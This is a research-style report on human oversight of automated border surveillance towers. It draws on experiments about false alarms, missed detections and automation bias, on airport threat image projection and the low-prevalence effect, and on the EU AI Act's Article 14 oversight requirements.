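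MIT Technology Review's *4 ways to address the failures we found along the US border's "virtual wall"* (2026) reports that tower footage is typically deleted after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. No rule requires a review when a person dies near a tower, and some of the bodies in the investigation lay unnoticed for weeks or months. The article calls on CBP to check each death against its tower records. The article's sources said the agency has never audited the deaths near its towers, although it has been able to since at least 2015.

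In at least one case, there was time to send help. Graciela Gómez Hernández, 30, crossed into the mountains near San Diego on September 14, 2025, and sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked. In her last message, sent that afternoon, she said she could not go on. Perlmutter reports that a General Dynamics tower a mile away had a view of the place where she died, and that an Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away on the other side of a hill. Border Patrol did not answer when the reporters asked whether the General Dynamics tower was working.

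Her remains were collected about two weeks later. If footage was kept for the usual 30 days, the recordings from September 14 would have remained available for roughly another two weeks. The messages also narrowed the search to a single afternoon, far more precisely than any estimate from a body could. Someone with access to the system could have checked the tower's status, alerts and discarded images for those few hours. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

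Keeping all footage for longer would make such checks easier, but it would also reduce the privacy of people who live near the towers. Rosenthal (2026), in *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, describes an open house at a Border Patrol station in Texas where an agent demonstrated a new camera by zooming in on the neighborhood and panning across the reporter's house. The agents said they mainly used the cameras in remote areas. A year of recordings from such a camera would contain a great deal about people who had not crossed the border.

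CBP could keep much less footage and still learn what happened in many of these cases if it preserved recordings from the nearest towers whenever someone was reported dead or missing. Reports of missing people often come early enough for this. Cesar Ortigoza, of the search group the Armadillos, told the reporters that he gets as many as five calls a day from people looking for relatives at the border.

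According to Rosenthal, the artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales went near an autonomous tower on June 26, 2024, and then filed a Freedom of Information Act request for all the media CBP had obtained of him between noon and 3 p.m. He made the request into an artwork about the limits of transparency, but it would also serve as a small test of detection, because he knows when he was there and where he stood. Investigators would have to estimate the time and location for nearly all of the 1,050 people on the reporters' map.

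## Laboratory experiments on how false alarms and misses change operators' trust

When someone dies near a tower, people outside CBP can't tell whether the software or the operator failed. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides when an aid will fail and records what people do. Most have students perform a simulated control task for an hour or two, which is very different from working in a border control room. But they can test whether people learn to ignore real alarms after false ones, which could not be determined from the ignored South Korean alarms of 2021.

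### False alarms damage both kinds of trust

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students watched for problems in a simulated production plant using a warning indicator. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close they appeared to the information the students had to judge. The students partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the information being judged. A console that draws a box around a shape in a camera picture merges the two in much the same way.

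Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two separate dimensions, compliance and reliance. If they are fully independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The student had to work out whether the gauge had left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and press a key if it had. One group worked unaided. For the other three, a synthesized voice gave alerts, with these results over 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each:

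| Aid | Real alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Precision | Silence correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, so a student whose aid never missed anything could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. A student whose aid never gave a false alarm could have pressed the key as soon as they heard the voice.

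Response times to real alerts were as expected. Students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), so misses had not reduced their compliance with alerts. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

But the false alarms also reduced reliance. While the aid was silent, students in that group were worse at keeping the ball on target than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues took this as evidence that the students in the false-alarm group were looking at the gauge when they did not need to.

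Overall, false alarms hurt performance on the gauge task more than misses did. The researchers measured how well students told real failures from harmless readings using *d*′, the measure from the two-sensor example that gives the distance between two normal curves in standard deviations. It was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the aid prone to false alarms. On the joystick task, the difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

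One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A person who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the error at once, but may discover a miss much later or never. They also suggest that the extra interruptions caused some of the damage, and that students may have been looking at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert.

This experiment does not show that a border agency should prefer misses. The screen flashed red or green after every trial, so students learned of each error within half a minute. They also knew that the miss-prone aid was unreliable and could check the gauge themselves, and they let only 5 percent of its misses pass. A border operator gets no such feedback and may have dozens of cameras to check instead of a gauge.

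Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, reached a different conclusion using a cockpit traffic display. Miss-prone alerts appeared to harm performance, while a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved it. Both results can be true, since some over-alerting may help even if an aid that alerts in 80 percent of harmless trials does harm.

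### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The slow responses in the false alarm group fit the common belief that people stop heeding an alarm that is often false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in real operations. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close to each other. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities to find out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how quickly.

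In a study of air traffic controllers, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the highest share of false alerts did not respond to true alerts later or less often than controllers elsewhere, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often at those facilities. The study therefore found no sign that false alerts led controllers to neglect true ones.

Zhou and Liao warn that operators may ignore alerts after too many false ones, but Wickens's 2009 research, which they cite as support, did not find that effect.

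In the experiment, 56 percent of the faulty aid's alerts were real, compared with 53 percent at the air traffic facilities. That difference is too small to explain why the students slowed down and the controllers didn't. A more likely reason is that the controllers already had a picture of the traffic when an alert came. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. The students had to turn away from the joystick task and do mental arithmetic to find out whether the voice was right.

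The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still responded to 93 percent of real alerts, but about 1.3 seconds later than those with the perfect aid. Such a short delay would be hard to find in radar tracks, which show a controller's decision only once the aircraft turns, climbs or descends. And a comparison of five facilities might not detect a modest effect, especially if the facilities differed in other ways, such as traffic.

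Other air traffic studies have found higher shares of false or unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at en route facilities were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they could have counted real alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances.

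*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports the most extreme case, in which experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace as false. Two real alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond to them. The same problem arises at a South Korean outpost with 320 false alarms a day. Operators have the strongest reason to ignore alarms where real ones are rarest, which is also where researchers have the fewest cases to study.

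Whether border operators resemble the controllers or the students depends on what their console shows. An operator who follows the raw video has some idea of what is happening before an alert arrives, but one who sees only filtered alerts has less information than the students, who could at least look at the gauge.

Pictures may help with compliance, though. An operator can recognize a cow in a second or so, with far less effort than reading that gauge, so a false alarm with a clear image probably damages compliance less than one without. But the image gives the operator no information about the cameras that raised no alert.

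### The first miss

People learn to check an aid that fails often, but they have little reason to check one that almost never fails. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when such a reliable aid does fail. In the experiment, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm.

Sixty-seven percent of participants identified the false alarm, and 34 percent identified the miss. Trust fell among participants who detected a failure and rose among those who did not. An operator who overlooks a miss may therefore trust the system more afterward.

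Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in an experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, that warning people in advance does not help much. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they learned of both misses.

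In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent failed to notice the missed fault before the situation became extremely critical, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were small, with about ten students in each comparison, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

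Three faults later, the aid missed another one, which 22 percent of the students without the special training and 18 percent of the others overlooked. Experiencing a single miss had made the students more alert to misses, which the warning had not, presumably because the cabin readings eventually made the fault obvious. A border crossing that nobody notices does not make the operator more alert.

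Students who had experienced misses during training checked the system more while the aid was silent, making about 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14. But they were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of all the students followed its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training. The students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look around more when it was silent. Border operators get plenty of similar practice from false alarms, but these two experiments suggest that it does little to make them check for misses.

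In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether people check an aid less the longer it works well, using 88 engineering students and the same kind of simulation. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. About 14 percent of students followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 11 percent after 20. An earlier failure cut the share who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20.4 percent to 4.5 percent. Students who had not yet encountered a failure reported increasing trust as the session went on, but they did not significantly change how much they checked.

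Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at it without properly taking it in. A log showing that an operator opened an image is therefore weak evidence that the operator examined it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency among both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, while the Berlin experiments gave more encouraging results for training. The difference may partly reflect different standards, because exposure to failures in those experiments greatly reduced some errors but still left roughly one student in five overlooking a miss.

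For a border agency, the closest equivalent would be to show trainees recordings of people for whom the software raised no alert, have them review the footage, and then tell them whom they overlooked. The agency would first have to find or stage such recordings. It would also have to repeat the exercise, because Bahner and colleagues tested their students right after training and did not measure whether the effect lasted for months.

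### How much of the decision is the operator's?

CBP emphasizes that its agents make the final decision about what a tower has detected. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to such decisions. If *Y* is the aid's classification and *X* is the operator's decision, then

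human contribution = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the decision, a measure of how uncertain it is:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible decision. For a choice between two options, entropy is 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if the operator always chooses the same one. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the aid's classification is known. If operators always do what the aid indicates, nothing remains and their contribution is 0. If they pay no attention to it and decide independently, their contribution is 100 percent.

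Suppose an aid flags half of all events, and the operator agrees with it 90 percent of the time, whether or not it flags something. Then *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, and

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the operator's contribution is 47 percent. If the aid improves and the operator comes to agree with it 99 percent of the time, the contribution falls to 8 percent. The operator still has the final word on every event.

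Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the responsibility measure with how people behave. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with a red or green indicator to help them. Each student worked with both a weak indicator, which detected 69 percent of defects and had a false alarm rate of 31 percent, and a good one, which detected 87 percent and had a false alarm rate of 13 percent. Half the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and half saw harder ones.

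| Student's task | Aid | Contribution with the best use of the aid | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

Participants contributed less as the aid improved, but students with the hard task didn't reduce their contribution nearly enough. With the good aid, they contributed almost four times the optimal amount, which made their results worse. Together, the students and the aid achieved a *d*′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so the students would have done better to follow the aid every time.

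A high score on this measure is therefore not necessarily good. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100 percent. The measure shows whether the operator influences the decisions, and someone still has to check whether that influence improves them.

Applying the measure to the opening table of 100,000 events gives a rough idea of how filtering affects the operator's contribution. If the operator sends agents to every real alert and to one false alarm in ten, and does nothing when there is no alert, the operator's contribution is about 36 percent with 1,094 alerts. It falls to about 17 percent after the agency raises the threshold and the system produces only 180 alerts. In both cases the operator contributes nothing to decisions about events that raise no alert, including those in which a person is present.

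The original model leaves this problem out. Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon system that detects everything nearby with certainty and only has to classify it. They also assume that the human can always overrule the system when it classifies something as harmless, and that the human and the system use uncorrelated information. Border operators cannot overrule the software's decision to discard an image if they never see it. When they receive an alert, they often judge the same image the software classified, so a blurred image may cause both to err.

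### What a more precise alert justifies

When sensor fusion makes alerts more precise, operators are right to act on them more readily. In the two-sensor example, fusion raised precision from 4 to 31 percent, so an operator who still treated alerts as almost certainly false would be mistaken.

Combining sensors and setting a stricter threshold on a single sensor both made alerts more precise. But with the stricter threshold, someone who walked by had a 38 percent chance of raising no alert, compared with 10 percent with the combined sensors. Operators should comply more with alerts from either system than with alerts from the original one, but they should rely less on the system with the stricter threshold when it is silent.

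Operators are unlikely to learn from experience that the system now misses more people, since silence is correct more than 99.8 percent of the time with either system. They do notice that the false alarms have largely gone. False alarms made Dixon and colleagues' students check more when the aid was silent, so removing them may make operators check less, even if the system now misses more people.

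That extra checking was wasted in the laboratory, because the aid never missed anything. At a border, it might occasionally catch someone the system missed. But an operator with 1,000 false alarms to clear has little time to look at cameras that haven't raised an alarm, and fewer false alarms might leave more time for this. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on what else the agency gives its operators to do.

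### From students to night shifts

The most obvious difference between these experiments and border work is that the events operators had to detect were much more frequent in the laboratory. The gauge failed in half of Dixon and colleagues' trials, 40 percent of the rectangles came from defective items, and the spacecraft had a fault about every seven minutes. In the border example, one event in a thousand is relevant. An operator may wait all night for a real alert, so the laboratory results probably understate how hard it is to stay attentive.

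The other big difference between these experiments and border surveillance is feedback. Students often learned within seconds whether they had been right, which let them adjust their trust to the aid's reliability. The laboratory finding that a single miss makes people more careful applies only to misses they find out about.

The sessions were also short. Reichenbach and colleagues found no difference between 5 and 20 correct diagnoses, but 20 took only two hours, so their result doesn't rule out a decline in checking over six months of uneventful shifts. These students also didn't work through the night, when tiredness could plausibly make both slow responses and "looking without seeing" more common.

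Professional operators have some advantages over laboratory participants. They know the terrain, may know which camera gives trouble in the wind, and have colleagues to ask. The air traffic controllers kept responding promptly despite many false alerts, but they were in continuous contact with the traffic, and a border operator with a heavily filtered console lacks that kind of contact. Experience alone gives little protection against complacency, which also affects experts.

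The aids in these experiments were mostly simple, such as a colored square or a recorded word. Current border software shows a picture and a label, which makes an alert easier to judge but might also make a wrong label more persuasive. An agency could test this by replaying recorded shifts with known crossings on its own operators' consoles late at night, with some of the alerts removed, and counting how many crossings the operators find.

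## Airport baggage screening: rare targets and planted test images

To find out how many crossings its operators overlook, a border agency would have to stage some or dig them out of old recordings. Airports get this kind of information during ordinary work. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and logs whether the screener notices them, so a supervisor can count overlooked threats as easily as false alarms. (Researchers in this field call an overlooked threat a miss. In a border control room it would be an operator error, because the image did reach a person.)

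### Planting a threat in a real bag

Many countries require this method, threat image projection (TIP), according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It works like this:

1. The system holds a library of X-ray images of prohibited items, such as guns and explosives.
2. While a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software merges one of these images into the image of the bag.
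3. The screener, who sees what looks like a bag with a gun in it, decides whether to clear it.
4. If the screener reports the threat, a message appears at once to say that it was a test image.
5. The system logs the result. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

*Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss security-screening research center CASRA, estimates that threat image projection (TIP) raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 percent. The log records every planted image, so a screener's detection rate is the number of planted images found divided by the number planted.

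A screener's detection rate on planted images becomes reliable only after many bags. If a screener finds 80 of 100 planted images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 percent, and planting 100 images takes 2,500 to 5,000 bags when 2 to 4 percent of bags get one. The images also have to be realistic. If merging them into the X-ray image of a bag leaves visible traces, screeners may learn to spot the traces and score better than they would with a real gun. CASRA lists 2025 studies on these traces and on how well TIP data measure performance. Outsiders cannot check how well US screeners do because the results are classified.

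### How much rarity matters

Nearly all bags are harmless, and this in itself makes people worse at finding the dangerous ones. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

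Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among expert radiologists reading mammograms in a working clinic. WBUR (2011) reported that the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12 percent when they read all 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting. Wolfe warned that many of the cases were difficult, so 30 percent is not the clinic's normal error rate. The comparison is still unusually well controlled because the images were the same both times.

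The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the 78 illegal items in a baggage-screening game each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

| Who searched | How often the target appeared | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, artificial bags | 50% | 7% |
| Volunteers, artificial bags | 1% | 30% |
| Radiologists, one sitting | 50% | 12% |
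| Radiologists, same cases in the clinic | Rarely | 30% |
| Game players, more common items | Over 1% per item | 8% |
| Game players, rarest items | Under 0.15% per item | 73% |

The rarest items in the game may also have been harder to recognize, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the players seem to have adjusted to the frequency of each item separately. If border operators do the same, they will be best at spotting people who look like the ones they usually see, and worse at spotting someone who has collapsed.

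Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues later showed newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may account for some of the carry-over, since the fifth set came last.

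### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Rarity could cause people to miss more targets in three ways. Their sensitivity could fall, meaning they become worse at telling a knife from an umbrella. They could shift their decision criterion, the human equivalent of an alert threshold, and demand more evidence before calling something a knife. Or they could stop searching sooner and never look at the knife.

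Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the frequency of targets affected people's decision criterion and how long they took to answer that no target was present, but not their sensitivity. They concluded that rarity affects both the judgment of each object and the decision to stop looking. Eye-tracking research supports the effect on the decision to stop. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

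*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis so far, pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the change in sensitivity was small and could have been due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

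A stricter criterion is what one would expect from somebody who simply tries to be right as often as possible. Take a screener who can tell dangerous bags from harmless ones as well as a single sensor could in the two-sensor example, with *d*′ = 2.56. Under the same normal model, the criterion that gives the fewest errors is

criterion = *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *b*)/*b*) / *d*′,

where *b* is the base rate. If half the bags are dangerous, the logarithm is zero and the criterion is 1.28, which produces 10 percent misses and 10 percent false alarms. If one bag in a hundred is dangerous, the best criterion rises to 3.07. The screener now misses 70 percent of the dangerous bags.

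In 10,000 bags, this screener makes about 80 errors, 70 of them misses. A screener who kept the old criterion would make 1,000 errors, only 10 of them misses. Keeping the old criterion makes sense if a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss at an airport surely is that bad, but the screener faces a queue of annoyed passengers after every false alarm and hardly ever sees a real bomb.

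Some errors come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row can get used to pressing that key and press it too soon. They can catch such slips if they are allowed to take back their last answer. Changes in sensitivity may also play some part, since Becker and colleagues cite the experiment with newly trained screeners as one of the reports that found such a change.

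### What planted images do for the screener

If people miss rare targets mostly because they demand too much evidence or stop searching too early, many of those misses are avoidable, but preventing them has been surprisingly hard. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy worked. It inserted short bursts of images with many targets and told people after each image whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, and this made no difference.

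Becker and colleagues found that planted targets scattered through the work, as in TIP, did as well as bursts. In a later experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and one of the two letters made up 80 percent of the planted targets. The students' detection rate rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent for that letter and from 66.9 to 69.9 percent for the other, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

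Planted targets therefore seem to help people find mainly targets that resemble them. Becker and colleagues think they work by making a particular target seem more common, which draws people's eyes toward its features. This limits their usefulness at airports, where threats vary widely. Searching for letters may exaggerate this limitation, though, since a gun and a knife have more in common than a T and an O. Earlier research cited by Becker and colleagues found that airports with threat image projection (TIP) detected more threats than airports without it, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

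Feedback can make people more or less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answer after every image became less willing, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing had been there. TIP feedback concerns only images that did contain something, so it makes targets seem more common. Border operators get almost no feedback when no alarm is raised, so their criterion for reporting a target may shift less than it does in a laboratory where feedback follows every answer.

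### Screeners with an explosives alarm

At many checkpoints, software also searches the image for explosives. In most countries, a bag that sets off the software's alarm goes straight to a second inspection. In others, the software draws a red frame around the suspicious area and the screener decides what to do, much as a border operator does with an alert.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger studied the second arrangement in 2020 with 122 airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and explosives in simulated X-ray images. The researchers compared a system like those then in use, one with fewer false alarms, and one that they activated for only a quarter of the bags. CASRA's newsletter gives these results:

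| Explosives alarm | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Alarms the screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners accepted closely followed precision, the share of alarms that were real. An ideal screener would also accept 30 percent of alarms if 30 percent were real, but would accept only the real ones. With the system modeled on current machines, the actual screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms for bare explosives (explosive material without wires or a detonator). As a result, the screeners and the system together found fewer bare explosives than the system would have found alone.

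The screeners did much better with complete bombs, finding between 79 and 88 percent, far more than the two weaker systems detected by themselves. Trained screeners recognize the parts of a bomb, whereas bare explosives often look like a harmless lump of organic material. The screeners also accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so their rejections weren't random.

The air traffic controllers had their own picture of the traffic, but a screener looking at a harmless-looking lump has little besides the alarm to judge by, and seems to rely on how often it has been wrong. A border operator would find a sharp picture of a cow easier to judge than a warm smudge at the edge of the camera's range. An agency that tracks only how many alerts its operators accept would not notice if they were dismissing the wrong ones.

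Precision was also much higher in the experiment than at an airport. Even with TIP and undercover tests, only 1 to 2 percent of images at a checkpoint contain real or simulated explosives. At 1.5 percent, with the experiment's detection and false alarm rates, precision would be about 6 percent for the system modeled on current machines and 15 percent for the one with fewer false alarms. If screeners continue to accept fewer alarms as precision falls, they would dismiss even more true alarms than they did in the experiment.

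CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of alarms are real, screeners send every bag with an alarm to a second inspection. It considers this feasible without extra staff if the system flags about 5 percent of bags. The border equivalent is sending an agent to every alert, which the southwest sectors could not come close to doing in 2005. Airport software has improved since the experiment, and some machines detect over 80 percent of explosives with false alarm rates below 10 percent.

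### A frame in the wrong place

An alarm can also distract from a threat elsewhere in the same image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 screeners and included 99 in the analysis. The explosives alarm detected 75 percent of bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms in 534 images. The wrong alarms all appeared on harmless bags for one group, on bags with a gun or knife in a different place for another, and on a mixture of the two for a third.

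Screeners missed more knives when some of the frames were in the wrong place, a difference of about 8 percentage points between groups. Only half of the knife bags in the second group had a misplaced frame, so if those bags account for the whole effect, detection fell by about 16 points for them. Bomb detection hardly changed. The third group, whose wrong alarms were the least predictable, did no better than the second.

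The screeners rated their trust in the system at only about 3 out of 7 and rejected most of the wrong alarms. They knew that a frame could be wrong but still overlooked the knife next to it. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) advises screeners to inspect the entire image after an alarm. Border surveillance operators would do well to do the same before closing an alert, including when they find that the box on the screen contains a cow.

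### Searching what the software has set aside

In the studies described so far, screeners could see every image. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, included a system that hid the images it classified as safe, which is closer to a modern border console. Eighteen graduate students at Tsinghua University used this system and two others that showed every image. The software was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

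In the 90 percent group, students rated the system that hid images higher than the others on every measure of trust and said they were willing to let it sort out the safe bags. With six students per group, most of the differences could be chance. Even at 90 percent, the system would hide 3 of every 30 forbidden items, and students would have no way to find them. At 70 percent it would hide 9 of 30, and students in that group called this arrangement unacceptable. The researcher had told the students how reliable the software was, but border operators seldom have such a figure.

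Hiding the images that the software judges safe also changes how common targets are in the images the operator sees. Zhou set 30 percent of the images to contain a forbidden item. At 90 percent reliability, the software flags 34 of every 100 images, and 27 of those (79 percent) contain a forbidden item. Only 3 of the 66 hidden images do (under 5 percent), so anyone who checks them has a much harder search.

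The contrast is much larger with the border numbers in the opening table, where about one alert in 12 was real but only one in 20,000 events without an alert involved a relevant person or vehicle. Someone who reviews 500 randomly chosen unalerted clips per shift would find a missed person or vehicle about once every 40 shifts.

That reviewer would probably overlook some of them. If the reviewer finds 27 percent, as the game players did with the rarest items, the chance of finding nobody in 120 shifts is about 44 percent, even though three missed people would on average have appeared on the screen. After half a year of careful work, the reviewer could wrongly conclude that the software misses nobody.

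The software failed to recognize the people in this pile, so they may be harder for a reviewer to see, depending on why it failed. A person too faint for the software to detect may also be too faint for the reviewer, but a group it labeled as cattle might be obvious to anyone who opens the clip.

TIP offers a partial remedy. If the agency planted ten known people among the 500 clips, it could use the reviewer's detection rate on them to correct the count of misses. The planted clips should also make the reviewer search more thoroughly. For the full benefit, the planted people would have to resemble those the software misses, but an agency that has never looked for such misses has few examples to copy.

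### Where bags and borders differ

An airport screener sees the whole bag in one image and has to clear it before it moves on, usually within a time limit (15 seconds at many airports). A border scene has no clear edges or endpoint, and a person may cross it while the operator is watching another camera. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that waiting for a brief event is a different task from examining an image that stays on the screen. The airport experiments therefore apply better to someone reviewing recorded clips than to someone watching live video.

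European rules give airport screeners a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening, whereas CBP's agents spend long shifts in front of computers.

*Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, by the screening equipment maker Smiths Detection, describes screeners who increasingly get only the images the software is uncertain about. In this respect, airports are becoming more like borders. If the practice becomes general, people will no longer inspect every bag, and airports will need a way to check the bags that the software cleared.

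Threat image projection (TIP) tests the software only if the agency inserts the test image before the software classifies the scene. An image that appears only on the screener's display tests only the screener. Even when the software is included, the test starts from a ready-made picture, so it cannot show whether a camera in fog would have registered a real person. Airports cover that gap with undercover tests, in which someone takes a simulated explosive through the checkpoint. The border equivalent would be a seeded test in which a person walks past the tower.

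## What European and US law requires of human oversight at the border

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require border surveillance systems to let a person oversee them, while US budget laws since 2025 have required new surveillance towers to work without continuous human control. Neither the Act nor the budget laws explicitly require anyone to look for people the system missed. Many countries require airports to test their screeners with planted images of weapons, but the main EU and US rules on AI in border surveillance contain no similar requirement.

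### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the agency that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's copy with amendments from July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

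**Understanding the system's limits and monitoring it** includes watching for malfunctions and unexpected performance. This clause comes closest to covering missed detections. An operator who knows that a tower detects far fewer people in fog can ask for a patrol on a foggy night. But knowing the usual detection rate doesn't help an operator notice that it has dropped, because the only visible sign is fewer alerts.

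The article calls for awareness of **automation bias**, which it describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness alone may not help much. In the simulated spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail did not notice its first miss in time.

**Interpreting the output correctly.** A picture and a confidence score help an operator interpret an alert. To interpret the absence of an alert, the operator would need to know how likely it is that somebody is there anyway. That depends on the detection rate and on how many people cross, and agencies rarely know either.

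**Disregard, override or reverse the output.** An operator can close a false alarm but cannot reverse a decision that never appears on the screen. A lawyer could argue that the label "cow" is an output even if the software hides it, so the operator must be able to reverse it. If a court agreed, a console that hides every discarded image might be unlawful. The argument wouldn't cover a person whom no sensor registered, because the software would have produced no label.

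**Intervene or stop the system.** A stop button makes sense for a machine that does harm by continuing to run. Stopping a surveillance filter either brings back the unfiltered alerts that overwhelmed dispatchers in 2005 or cuts off all alerts, so the console looks the same as it does on a night with no activity.

### The two-person check

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a database without those people taking part. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

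Most surveillance towers would not need the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a thermal camera that only detects that a person is present is outside this category because it does not identify anyone.

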